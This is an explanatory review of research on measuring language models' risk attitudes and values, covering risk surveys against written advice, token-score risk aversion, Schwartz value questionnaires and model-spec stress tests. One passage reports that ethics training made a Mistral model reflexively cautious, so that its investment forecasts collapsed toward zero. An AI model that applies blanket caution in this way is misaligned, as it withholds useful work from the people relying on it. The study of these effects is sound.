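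The small gambles offered a choice between a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10 and a sure payment of $0 to $10. To encourage serious answers, people had a one-in-ten chance of receiving real money based on one of their choices. The models received the gambles as requests for advice from a user. They also received five larger gambles, with prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion.

The third kind of test used 508 personal dilemmas that participants wrote and 26 that the researchers selected from almost 900,000 real chatbot prompts. Each model wrote replies, and a judge model compared them in pairs for riskiness. In a separate task, each model read a bold reply by Grok 4.20 and a cautious one by GPT-5.6 Terra, and rated its preference from −2 (strongly prefers the cautious reply) to +2 (strongly prefers the bold one). The 254 people who wrote the dilemmas rated replies to their own, and the other 293 wrote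 replies to someone else's.

Only 29 of the 54 models entered the main analysis. To qualify, a model had to answer at least 95% of a set of questions on the economics of risk correctly and be consistent on every test. For example, when choosing between a gamble and a sure payment that kept rising, it had to come close to switching from the gamble to the payment only once. When its own replies to the same dilemma were compared, at least 40% of the comparisons had to end in a tie. The researchers also excluded about a third of the people they recruited, for reasons such as failed attention checks and suspected use of AI.

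### Survey scores and the riskiness of advice

Fish and colleagues describe the models as slightly more risk averse than people and less varied. On DOSPERT, models averaged 2.67 and people 3.03, a gap of half a human standard deviation. The standard deviation was 0.31 for models and 0.72 for people. The gap was wider for preferences between replies, where models averaged −1.35 and people −0.45. On the small gambles, however, people were slightly more cautious than models.

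Survey scores predicted which replies a model preferred. Each extra DOSPERT point was associated with an increase of 0.53 in models and 0.17 in people on the scale from −2 to +2. The scores also predicted how risky models' own written advice was, but not how risky people's was. Gamble scores predicted neither outcome in either group. Adding the small gambles to the survey raised the share of variation explained in models' preferences only from 27.8% to 28.0%.

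The researchers conclude that the survey's predictive power is "amplified" in models. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the survey has any predictive power. By a rough calculation, the difference between 0.53 and 0.17 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The survey also explains much less of the variation in people, under 2%, but each person rated replies to only two dilemmas, while each model rated replies to 508, so the models' averages contain much less noise.

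To measure the effect on advice more directly, the researchers recorded whether each of 44,196 replies recommended the riskier of two options, such as quitting a job instead of keeping it. They predicted this from the DOSPERT scores of the model and the user. Each extra point on the model's score raised the predicted chance of a riskier recommendation by 5.1 percentage points (95% interval about 0.6 to 9.6).

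The 29 models cover only a small part of the seven-point scale, from 2.06 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.34 for Grok 4.20. Given this 1.28-point difference, Grok is predicted to recommend the bolder option about 6.5 percentage points more often than Gemini (1.28 × 5.1).

DOSPERT survey scores account for only part of the variation in how risky the models' written advice is. The published scores imply a correlation of about 0.40 between the two, so the survey explains roughly 16% of the variance between models. If we compare each model only with others from the same company, the correlation drops to about 0.34, a value that could be due to chance with so few models.

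| Model | DOSPERT score | Premium on large gambles | Riskiness of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.34 | −0.13 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.08 | −0.43 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.57 | −0.39 | −0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.54 | −0.39 | −0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.46 | −0.40 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.27 | −0.42 | 0.04 |

The last column gives Bradley–Terry scores, where zero is the average of the 29 models. GPT-4.1 gave the riskiest advice despite a below-average survey score. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most cautious advice, although its survey score was higher than GPT-4.1's. Someone who used the survey to pick the more cautious of these two models would therefore have picked GPT-4.1.

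### Why ten-dollar gambles fail

When given a small gamble, models often multiply the probability by the prize and recommend whichever option has the higher expected value. Fourteen of the 29 models had exactly the score that this rule produces, so the small gambles could not distinguish between them, even though they gave noticeably different advice. People's scores varied about ten times as much as the models'.

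The models' calculation is reasonable. Under the assumption about wealth used above, a person with $50,000 would value a 50% chance of $10 at less than a cent under $5, so someone can reasonably be cautious with large sums and still look risk neutral when the prize is $10. Many people are cautious even with such small amounts, which is why psychologists and economists can learn something from their choices.

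Fish and colleagues found that differences between models appeared only at stakes of at least $1,000. On the large gambles, the average premium ranged from −0.05 for Grok 4.3 to −0.51 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning that Grok's certainty equivalent was typically about 95% of the expected value and Claude's about half. Researchers can't afford to offer people real gambles of this size, so there is no human comparison.

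Questions with larger stakes produced more varied scores, but those scores still did not predict advice. For example, given a choice between a 1% chance of $10 million and a sure $30,000, Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5 recommended the sure payment. Asked how likely they would be to go whitewater rafting at high water, Grok answered 6, Claude 5 and Gemini 1. Grok was bold and Gemini cautious in both cases, but Claude was bold about rafting and cautious about money. Most Anthropic models show the same split.

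The researchers suggest that Claude's survey score may reflect openness to new experiences, while its choices in gambles may reflect caution about money specifically. That explanation is incomplete, because they got similar results using only DOSPERT's questions about financial risks. The form of the question may matter more than its subject. Claude can use the stated odds of a gamble to calculate an answer, but the survey gives no odds, and neither do most people who ask whether to change career.

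### Checks on the advice scores

The advice scores depend on the judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. On replies to the participants' own dilemmas, its verdict exactly matched the participants' 66% of the time, compared with 39% expected by chance. If a tie counts as agreement with any verdict, the figure rises to 92%, but chance would then give 88%. Two other judge models ranked the 29 models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. The ranking is therefore not a quirk of one judge, but all three could rate riskiness differently from people in the same way. Contreras found a similar problem with ratings of responsiveness.

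A confident style might also make ordinary advice sound risky. To test this, the researchers reduced each reply to the option it recommended. The new ranking of models correlated at about 0.9 with the original. For the preference task, they had five models rewrite the bold and cautious replies in their own styles, and in some versions the same model rewrote both. The scores stayed nearly the same, with rank correlations of at least 0.92.

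Fish and colleagues did not detect models telling adventurous users what they want to hear, but they can't exclude it. The coefficient on the user's own DOSPERT score was 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points per survey point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Its 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, so the user's attitude could matter as much as the model's. The test used attitudes that users had reported in a separate questionnaire, so it also can't show how models respond when a user openly pleads for encouragement.

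Rewording the prompts did not change the main result, but the link between survey scores and advice grew stronger when models reasoned for longer before answering. At the lowest reasoning setting, survey scores still predicted which replies a model preferred, but no longer clearly predicted the advice it wrote. Chatbots often answer with little reasoning, and the survey may be a poor guide to those answers.

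### Newer models and the 25 left out

After the main study, Fish and colleagues tested seven newer models. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed the entry requirements. For the other five (Gemini 4 Argon, the Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, and the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-6.1), they used the formula fitted to the original 29 models to predict each model's advice from its DOSPERT results. The results loosely followed the trend. Predicting the advice of models that did not yet exist is a harder test than reanalysing the old data, but five models are too few to show how accurate the method is.

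Excluding 25 of the original 54 models limits the conclusion further. Noise weakens correlations, so the survey will probably look more predictive among the remaining models than it would for a model picked at random. Dropping a model whose answers are mostly noise is still reasonable, because its average doesn't describe a preference. The rule was also strict in one respect, since a model with steady survey answers and advice would still be dropped if its choices between gambles were erratic. The researchers say there is no standard cut-off and that they chose lenient ones.

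The exclusions were also uneven across developers. All three xAI models passed, as did seven of nine from Anthropic, six of nine from Google and ten of 18 from OpenAI. Among models from Chinese companies, only two of nine from DeepSeek and one of six from Moonshot passed. The result therefore applies mainly to American models.

Fish and colleagues recommend the survey as a way to estimate, with little effort, how risky a new model's advice will be. But before trusting the estimate, a user has to know that the model is consistent, and one of the consistency checks uses the model's replies to the dilemmas. The user could simply score those replies instead. The survey could still work as a quick first screen of many models, followed by a direct test of the ones that matter.

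These exclusions may become less of a problem. More capable models gave more consistent answers on all eight tests, although the evidence was weaker for the small gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues found a similar trend in successive OpenAI models' choices between gambles. But recent models can still fail, as Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did, and Fish and colleagues mention research in which more reasoning made models less coherent on safety tasks.

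### Risk aversion in token scores

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used logits to study how models trade off return against risk. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before software converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers can read the strength of an open model's preference directly from these scores, whereas with people they have to infer it from repeated choices.

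Researchers asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, A and B, and to answer with a single letter. For the seven open models, they read the logits of the two letters. For the five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they estimated risk attitudes from repeated choices. The gap between the logits of A and B shows how strongly a model prefers one portfolio, because the conversion from logits to probabilities has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model.

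Each portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. The standard deviation measures how far the actual return is likely to be from the expected one. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values a portfolio at

value = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

where a positive β means risk aversion. Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has 10% and 30%. The bracket equals 125 for A and 1,000 for B. GPT-4o's estimated β was 0.007, which makes A worth 5 − 0.875 = 4.1 and B worth 10 − 7 = 3.0, so it should choose A. GPT-4o mini's β was 0.004. For that model A is worth 4.5 and B 6.0, so it should choose B. Two models from the same company would thus invest a user's money differently.

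All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 for two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Many of these models are small and all are now fairly old. They also answered without reasoning first, unlike most of the models that Fish and colleagues tested.

Buchanan and Foster also checked whether the choices were consistent enough to count as preferences, and in some ways they were. Every model ranked a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk above one with a lower return and higher risk. Models rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

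The models also did badly on two other checks. In the first, both letters stood for the same portfolio, so a consistent model should pick each letter half the time. Nine of the twelve models almost always picked the same letter. In the second, the researchers added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two. This should not have affected the choice between the original two, but it shifted the odds in every model. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.50 on this check, where 1 means no effect. That score corresponds to a threefold change in the odds, enough to turn an even choice into a 75% preference.

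In the researchers' further tests of the seven open models, favouring one letter affected choices even when the portfolios differed. Position alone determined 14% of the choices when one portfolio offered a higher return at a higher risk, and 42% when the two were about equally attractive according to the formula. A risk attitude ought to decide these cases. The results contradict the researchers' argument that favouring one letter has no economic consequence because it matters only when the portfolios are identical.

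Wording also changed the estimates. When the researchers repeated the test on the open models with the same numbers in a compact layout, Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, so a model that had looked like one of the most risk averse became almost risk neutral. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, which moved it from the top of the ranking to the middle. Most of the open models remained clearly risk averse under every wording, so the finding that they are generally risk averse is more reliable than any comparison between them.

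### Training and steering a risk attitude

A model's caution might be a side effect of training it to be ethical. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) first asked 30 models whether they were risk averse, risk neutral or risk loving, and how much of $10 they would put into an investment with an equal chance of doubling or losing the money. The models leaned towards risk aversion overall, and those that described themselves as more risk loving invested more.

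The researchers then trained versions of Mistral 7B on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The original model mostly called itself risk neutral. After training on all three qualities, it gave risk-averse answers 98% of the time. It also invested less and was more cautious when dividing money between shares and government bonds. Instructing it to love risk did not easily reverse the change.

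This caution also affected a forecasting task. The models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and scored how much each company would invest in future. The average score fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.050 after harmlessness training and 0.001 after training on all three qualities. Training on a single quality made the scores better predictors of what companies later spent, but the model trained on all three gave almost every company a score near zero, and its scores no longer predicted spending on their own.

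One small model is weak evidence about ethical training in general. The investment question is also a poor measure of risk aversion. Its expected gain is zero, so a risk-neutral investor has no reason to prefer any amount, and a risk-averse one should invest nothing. More recent results also don't fit a simple link between ethical training and caution. Anthropic trains Claude extensively on ethical principles, yet in Fish and colleagues' study the Claude models had some of the highest survey scores and gave bolder advice than the average model. They were cautious mainly about large gambles.

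Developers can also set a risk attitude deliberately. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two target values of β, 0.0001 and 0.0045. They measured β values of 0.00009 and 0.00456 on portfolios the model had not seen in training. The trained models also chose almost evenly between identical portfolios. However, the new portfolios had the same format as the training examples, and they did not test whether the change carried over to advice about careers or health.

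In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tested other kinds of task and changed the model without retraining it. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. To find one, they had Gemma 2 9B make 3,000 choices between gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. Each chosen gamble was paired with a new random one in the next round, so over time the sequence showed which gambles the model favoured. The researchers then looked for a pattern of internal activity that matched these preferences.

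Adding this pattern made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. The pattern also changed how the model rated 150 real-life risks, such as bungee jumping or trusting a stranger with personal information. When the model completed sentences about these risks, it used phrases like "slightly risky" more often with the pattern added, and more disapproving language with it subtracted.

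Zhu and colleagues changed one model and found that several of its answers moved together, whereas Fish and colleagues compared different unmodified models and found that gambles don't predict advice. These findings are compatible, because a shared influence within one model need not explain the differences between models. Zhu and colleagues' evidence for written text is thin, since it consists of word clouds and selected examples. Some of the events were immoral as well as risky, such as cheating in an exam, so the vector may partly have changed how severely the model judged people.

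*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, examined whether models recommend to others the same generosity they would choose for themselves. The researchers gave ten open models the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and keeps all of it if the other player rejects the offer. A purely selfish player should offer nothing. Most of the models offered close to half, and the researchers estimate that most showed a stronger aversion to unequal outcomes than people typically do.

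Some models' choices depended heavily on their role. When Mistral Small 3.2 advised the player who divides the money, it recommended offering about 6%. When it was given the same description of the game but told to be that player, it offered about 51%. Llama 4 Scout changed almost as much. Presenting the decision as a currency exchange or adding a steering vector also made models more selfish, while giving them a fictional identity had less effect. The second half of the study measured patience by asking models whether to accept a job offer or wait for a better one. These choices were less consistent and are hard to interpret, because someone may accept an early offer out of either caution or impatience.

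Cook and colleagues did not run a similar comparison for risk. If risk appetite depended on the role as strongly as Mistral's generosity did, a survey about the model's own behaviour should predict its advice poorly. In their survey, Fish and colleagues asked models what they would do themselves, and in their gambles they asked what a user should do, but only the survey predicted the advice.

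## Basic human values in questionnaires and everyday requests

Testing attitudes such as risk appetite one at a time doesn't show how they fit together. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* offers a broader scheme of ten values that people in all cultures recognise. Schwartz designed it for people, but it has become the most common framework for studying values in language models.

### Ten values in a circle

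| Value | What it means | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared by openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
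| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

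The values form a circle, and the table lists them in order, so the last row is next to the first. Neighbouring values have similar motives, so someone who values independence usually likes novelty too. Values five rows apart are opposites, because acting on one often means neglecting the other. Schwartz (2022) describes the conflicts between power and universalism, and between tradition and hedonism, as nearly universal. These are tendencies across many people, and some individuals rate both sides highly.

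The Human Values Scale that Miotto and colleagues gave GPT-3 is the 21-item version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments* also includes a 40-item version. A newer version has 57 items and divides the ten values into 19 narrower ones. In the scoring below, 6 means "very much like me".

Researchers average the ratings for each value, then subtract the respondent's average for the whole questionnaire:

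centred score = average for the value − average for all items

Suppose a model averages 5.6 on benevolence, 4.4 on power and 5.0 overall. Its centred scores are +0.6 for benevolence and −0.6 for power. A second model that answers one point lower on every question gets the same centred scores. Centring therefore removes a general tendency to agree, which may have inflated all ten of GPT-3's scores. But it also makes a respondent who cares strongly about everything look the same as one who cares about nothing.

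### Whether a model's values hang together

If a model has values in the sense that people do, its answers should follow the circle. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues tested this on six models with the 57-item questionnaire in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (2025). They asked all the questions in each conversation and treated it as one respondent. This avoids the problem in Miotto and colleagues' study, where answers to different items were unconnected.

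The researchers ran 300 conversations for each of five prompts. One prompt gave only the questionnaire's instructions. The other four each added a persona for the model to answer as: someone with a particular name, someone of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, a character the model had invented, or a person who holds one particular value, such as caring about protecting nature from pollution.

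For each prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly every pair of values correlated across the 300 conversations. They then drew a map on which strongly correlated values are close together, and lined it up with a map based on 53,472 people. The table shows the sum of the squared distances between the two maps, where 0 means they are identical. These results are from runs at temperature zero.

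| Model | Plain prompt | Name | Demographic details | Invented character | One named value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

With the plain prompt, the values did not form a human-like circle. GPT-4 also ranked obeying rules first of the 19 values and caring for those close to them 18th, while people rank these 16th and first. The missing circle is weak evidence that a model's own values conflict, because correlations between values are meaningful only if respondents differ, and the plain-prompt conversations hardly differed from one another.

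Naming one value also changed the scores of the others. The named value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle came next, and in five of the six models the scores fell steadily towards the opposite side. A developer who tells a chatbot to value safety may therefore also get answers that favour tradition and reject novelty.

Rozen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have a deep, implicit understanding of how human values relate. But their prompts created most of the differences between respondents by naming values from all around the circle, so the models only had to match each named value with related ones. The experiment shows that a model can answer like a person with coherent values when prompted to, but it doesn't show that the default assistant answers that way.

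### Questionnaires the models already know

A model could also have learned the circle from textbooks on Schwartz's theory. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models accurately recalled items and how researchers score them, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. The study covers only English items, and the models may be less familiar with translated questionnaires.

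A model that can produce a target score on request won't necessarily do so unprompted. But its familiarity with the tests makes coherent answers weaker evidence of stable values, because that familiarity could produce them just as easily. Using items that appear in no published questionnaire avoids part of this problem.

### Items taken from real requests

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, built such items from real requests. They filtered about 1.1 million texts down to 104, with 26 from each of four sources: two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o then wrote five different replies to each request, for a total of 520.

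The researchers used survey data from 681 people to determine which value each reply expressed. Participants completed the 21-item questionnaire and rated how similar replies were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each reply. A reply became an item for security, for example, if people who valued security more also identified more with the reply. The correlation had to be at least 0.3 and statistically significant.

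This procedure can produce surprising labels. People who identified with a reply advising a lonely user to contact family, old friends or colleagues tended to value achievement (correlation 0.49) and power (0.37) more and benevolence less (−0.34), although the advice sounds benevolent. Han, Choi and colleagues also checked 20 items from each of two older datasets in which people or models had judged the values. Raters' own values supported the original label for only one item in the first dataset and two in the second.

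Chance could explain some of the surprises. The researchers tested 5,200 correlations, pairing each of 520 replies with each of ten values. With 46 raters, about 4% of unrelated pairs would pass the cut-off in one direction or the other, so chance alone would produce about 220 links. The researchers found 549, so up to two-fifths of them may be accidental.

The researchers point out that when a reply is linked to several values, those values usually fit the circle. This is only partly reassuring, because the raters' own values are correlated, so a reply that matches benevolence by accident will probably match universalism too.

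*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a later study by largely the same team, provides a better test. The team found the links using four-fifths of the raters and checked them on the rest, who did identify more with replies that matched their own values. The labels as a group therefore contain real information, although many individual ones may be wrong.

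### What 44 models favour

Han, Choi and colleagues asked 44 models to rate the same replies on the same six-point scale. They averaged the ratings over three wordings and both orders of the answer options, then centred the scores. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Benevolence | Security | Self-direction | Tradition | Power | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.65 | −0.35 | −0.33 |
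| DeepSeek R1 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.70 | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 | −0.14 | −0.34 | −0.37 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.53 | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| Grok 2 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.59 | −0.56 | −0.29 | −0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on tradition, power and achievement. Universalism was often close behind the top three. People also tend to rank benevolence first and power last, so this profile is not especially unusual. Newer models have since replaced all the models in the table.

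Claude 3.5 Haiku's scores are close to zero for all ten values. It might hold the values equally, or it might have given nearly every reply the same rating. Small models often had similarly flat profiles. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the variance between the ten scores was 0.002 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.249 for the one with 14 billion.

Reasoning before answering made the profile more benevolent, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's benevolence score from 0.65 to 0.95. The researchers speculate that step-by-step reasoning reinforces ethical tendencies, but it may also give a model more opportunity to work out which answer makes a good impression.

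The requests in *Value Portrait* are more realistic than questionnaire items, but the models still describe themselves.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the replies as if it belonged to various groups. They compared the results with the values of 37,498 people in the European Social Survey.

| Difference | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition, men minus women | +0.58 | −0.11 |
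| Self-direction, men minus women | −0.37 | +0.03 |
| Hedonism, left-wing minus right-wing | +0.74 | +0.03 |
| Stimulation, left-wing minus right-wing | +0.39 | +0.07 |

GPT-4o greatly exaggerated the political differences and reversed both gender differences. In people, conformity, tradition and security rise steadily with age, but GPT-4o's scores for these values followed no clear pattern.

The sizes are not strictly comparable, because GPT-4o rated replies while people filled in a questionnaire. Song and colleagues removed this difference by having seven open models fill in the questionnaires. When the models played people of a certain gender, age, political leaning or education level, their values mostly shifted in the same direction as in real people. However, relative to the spread of each profile, the shifts were more than three times as large as in real people. A model used to simulate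 survey respondents could therefore exaggerate the differences between groups even when it gets their direction right.

### Questionnaires against the probability of replies

Song and colleagues then tested whether a questionnaire profile matches what a model is likely to write. They used eight open models, because they needed the probabilities the models assign to text. The models did not write anything for this comparison. For every request, the researchers calculated how probable each model found the five prepared replies, and used only the replies with a positive link to a value. A model's score for security, for example, is

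score = average over requests of (average log-probability of the replies linked to security)

A higher score means the model is more likely to produce those replies. The researchers ranked the ten values by this score and compared the result with the rankings from the questionnaires. The 40-item and 21-item questionnaires agreed well with each other, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. The ranking by score correlated at only 0.31 with the 40-item questionnaire and 0.28 with the 21-item one. Its correlation with the 40-item questionnaire ranged from −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B to 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B. In all eight models, power ranked higher by score than on the 40-item questionnaire, and hedonism ranked lower.

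The low agreement could mean that questionnaires misrepresent the models, or that the probabilities are a poor measure of values. The second explanation is a serious possibility. On the longer questionnaire, the value an item measures explained 53% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 23% expected by chance. For the probabilities, the value explained about 4%, no more than chance. If the probabilities of replies linked to the same value are unrelated, their average is mostly noise and can't correlate strongly with the questionnaire scores.

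These scores are likely to be noisy, partly because a reply's log-probability is the sum over all its tokens, so long replies score lower. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.3, a reply of 30 tokens scores about −36 and one of 45 tokens about −54, whatever values they express. When the researchers repeated the analysis with per-token averages, the questionnaires still agreed with each other significantly better than with the probabilities. But some requests make every reply harder to predict, and the formula doesn't correct for this by comparing each reply with others to the same request.

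People's ratings of the same replies do show a weak pattern. Among raters whose answers the researchers had not used to find the links, the value explained about 8% of the variation in average ratings, compared with 2% expected by chance. The effects of length and wording could easily hide a pattern this weak in the models' probabilities.

Song and colleagues also suggest that the difference arises because it is easy to tell what questionnaire items measure. When asked whether an item measures a given value, the models had F1 scores of about 0.7 for the questionnaires but only 0.09 for the replies to real requests. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since few people would guess that advice to call one's family measures achievement.

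In a more direct test, the researchers reworded the questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious. In a personality test, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others run out of things to say. On the values questionnaire, the share of variation explained by the value fell from 53% to 43%, a drop that could be due to chance. The new wording hid the values only slightly, since the models' F1 score for identifying them fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. The effect on the personality test was larger and clearer.

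Post-training seems to strengthen the response to obvious items. Across four pairs of models, the value explained 42% of the variation in the base models' answers and 61% in the assistants'. With the rewritten items, it explained about 45% in both. Four pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but all four changed in the same direction.

The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust a questionnaire profile, but it doesn't show what the models' real profile is. The researchers place their measure somewhere between a questionnaire and free writing. The result also fits the earlier evidence that trait scores rarely predict behaviour.

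### Values from the models' own words

Some researchers conclude that human value theories are the wrong starting point. Psychologists have long assumed that a language develops words for the differences between people that matter most. In the psycho-lexical approach, they therefore collect these words, then use statistics to find which ones go together.

In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to more than 30 models. They varied the sampling settings to create 525 "respondents" and asked each one, in several ways, which values its responses were based on. The answers contained 197 distinct value words, which the researchers sorted into three dimensions: competence (including accuracy and helpfulness), character (including empathy and kindness) and integrity (including fairness and transparency).

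Base models gave very different answers. They used 564 distinct words, such as "family", "health" and "faith", which fell into four groups resembling Schwartz's. The contrast suggests that models learn human values from text and that post-training replaces them with values that describe an assistant's role. But these lists are also self-descriptions, and assistants may be repeating the words developers use about them.

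In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise this reliance on self-description. They instead looked for values in text that models had written on many subjects, removed near-duplicates, and measured each remaining value in 33 models. Each model answered under 21 prompts that steered it towards different values, similar to those of Rozen and colleagues, for a total of 693 model-prompt combinations. They then used principal component analysis to reduce the values to five factors.

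| Factor | Values that define it most strongly | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | 0.72 |

The measurements come from a method that the same group describes in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025). A language model splits a text into short statements, and a second model classifies each one as supporting or opposing a value. If the second model assigns a probability of 0.8 to support and 0.1 to opposition, the statement scores 0.7. This model classified about 90% of statements from existing questionnaires correctly. On 791 blogs written by people, however,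 the method's scores for Schwartz's four groups of values correlated at no more than 0.09 with those of an established method that counts value words, so at least one of the two methods must measure values in blogs poorly.

Results for language models were steadier. Two very different sets of prompts gave profiles that correlated at 0.87 on average within a model. Risk-taking correlated negatively with social responsibility, rule-following and rationality, so these values do conflict, contrary to Biedma and colleagues' argument that the value dimensions of models do not conflict as human ones do. However, the steering prompts created much of the variation in the newer study, so the five factors may be a better description of the characters models can play than of the differences between ordinary assistants.

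### Whether the new factors describe models better

Ye, Zhang and colleagues compared their five factors with Schwartz's ten values and his four broader groups. They measured how well each system fits the correlations between the models' values, using CFI (higher is better) and RMSEA (lower is better), two standard statistics. They also tested how often each system correctly predicted which of two models is safer.

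| System | CFI | RMSEA | Correct safety predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 | 74% ± 16 |
| Schwartz's four groups | 0.56 | 0.10 | 81% ± 15 |
| Five factors | 0.68 | 0.12 | 87% ± 9 |

The five factors have the best CFI but the worst RMSEA. None of the systems fits well by the usual standards, which are a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most 0.08.

The comparison also gave the new system an advantage. The researchers derived the five factors from half of the measurements, dropped values that did not fit clearly, and tested the result on the other half, which came from the same models and prompts. For Schwartz's system, software assigned the same list of values to his categories by similarity of meaning, so a low score could reflect poor assignments as much as a poor theory.

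The safety ranges overlap considerably, so the six-percentage-point advantage over Schwartz's four groups is uncertain. The test is also close to circular, because the researchers measured the models' values from their answers to prompts in a safety benchmark, then used those values to predict safety scores from the same benchmark. For example, a model that responds to a dangerous request by talking about responsibility will score well on both responsibility and safety.

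Even if a value system made for language models predicted their safety clearly better than Schwartz's values did, that would not show that models need their own system. In an earlier comparison, Ye, Xie and colleagues found that Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, which were also developed for people, predicted models' safety better than Schwartz's values did.

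## Which value wins when two conflict

In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked several chatbots whether an internet company that serves both wealthy cities and poor rural communities should charge its rural customers less. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for pricing based on equity, while GPT-4.1 stressed profit.

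A rating scale could easily miss this difference, because a model can rate every value highly. Both models could give fairness and commercial success the top rating, much as GPT-3 scored above the human average on all ten of Schwartz's values. But the company can't charge rural customers both less and the same, so a recommendation has to favour one side at least slightly. A model that puts equity first for internet access might still put profit first for luxury watches, so researchers need to test many conflicts to find out which value it tends to favour.

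### A stress test of written rules

Zhang and colleagues looked for gaps in model specifications, the written rules that developers train their models to follow. For example, OpenAI tells its models to assume that users mean well but also to withhold dangerous information. These rules can conflict when a request could serve either research or harm. Models may respond differently when the specification doesn't settle such a conflict, so the researchers searched for requests on which models disagree.

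The study drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier research had found in real conversations with Claude. Three language models then wrote user requests that make it hard to satisfy both values in a pair, including versions in which the user clearly favours one value. In one request, a user about to face the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. This produced over 410,000 usable requests, and the main analysis covers about 300,000 of them.

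Twelve models replied: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each request, Claude Opus 4 first described a range of possible answers, from one that strongly opposes a value (0) to one that strongly favours it (6). A judge model then matched every reply to the closest description. Zhang and colleagues used these two steps because models give inconsistent results when asked directly for a number. They defined disagreement as

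disagreement = the larger of the two values' standard deviations across models

If six models score 5 on equity and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is the threshold for high disagreement. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000 of those. Removing near-duplicates left 43,960 requests with high disagreement.

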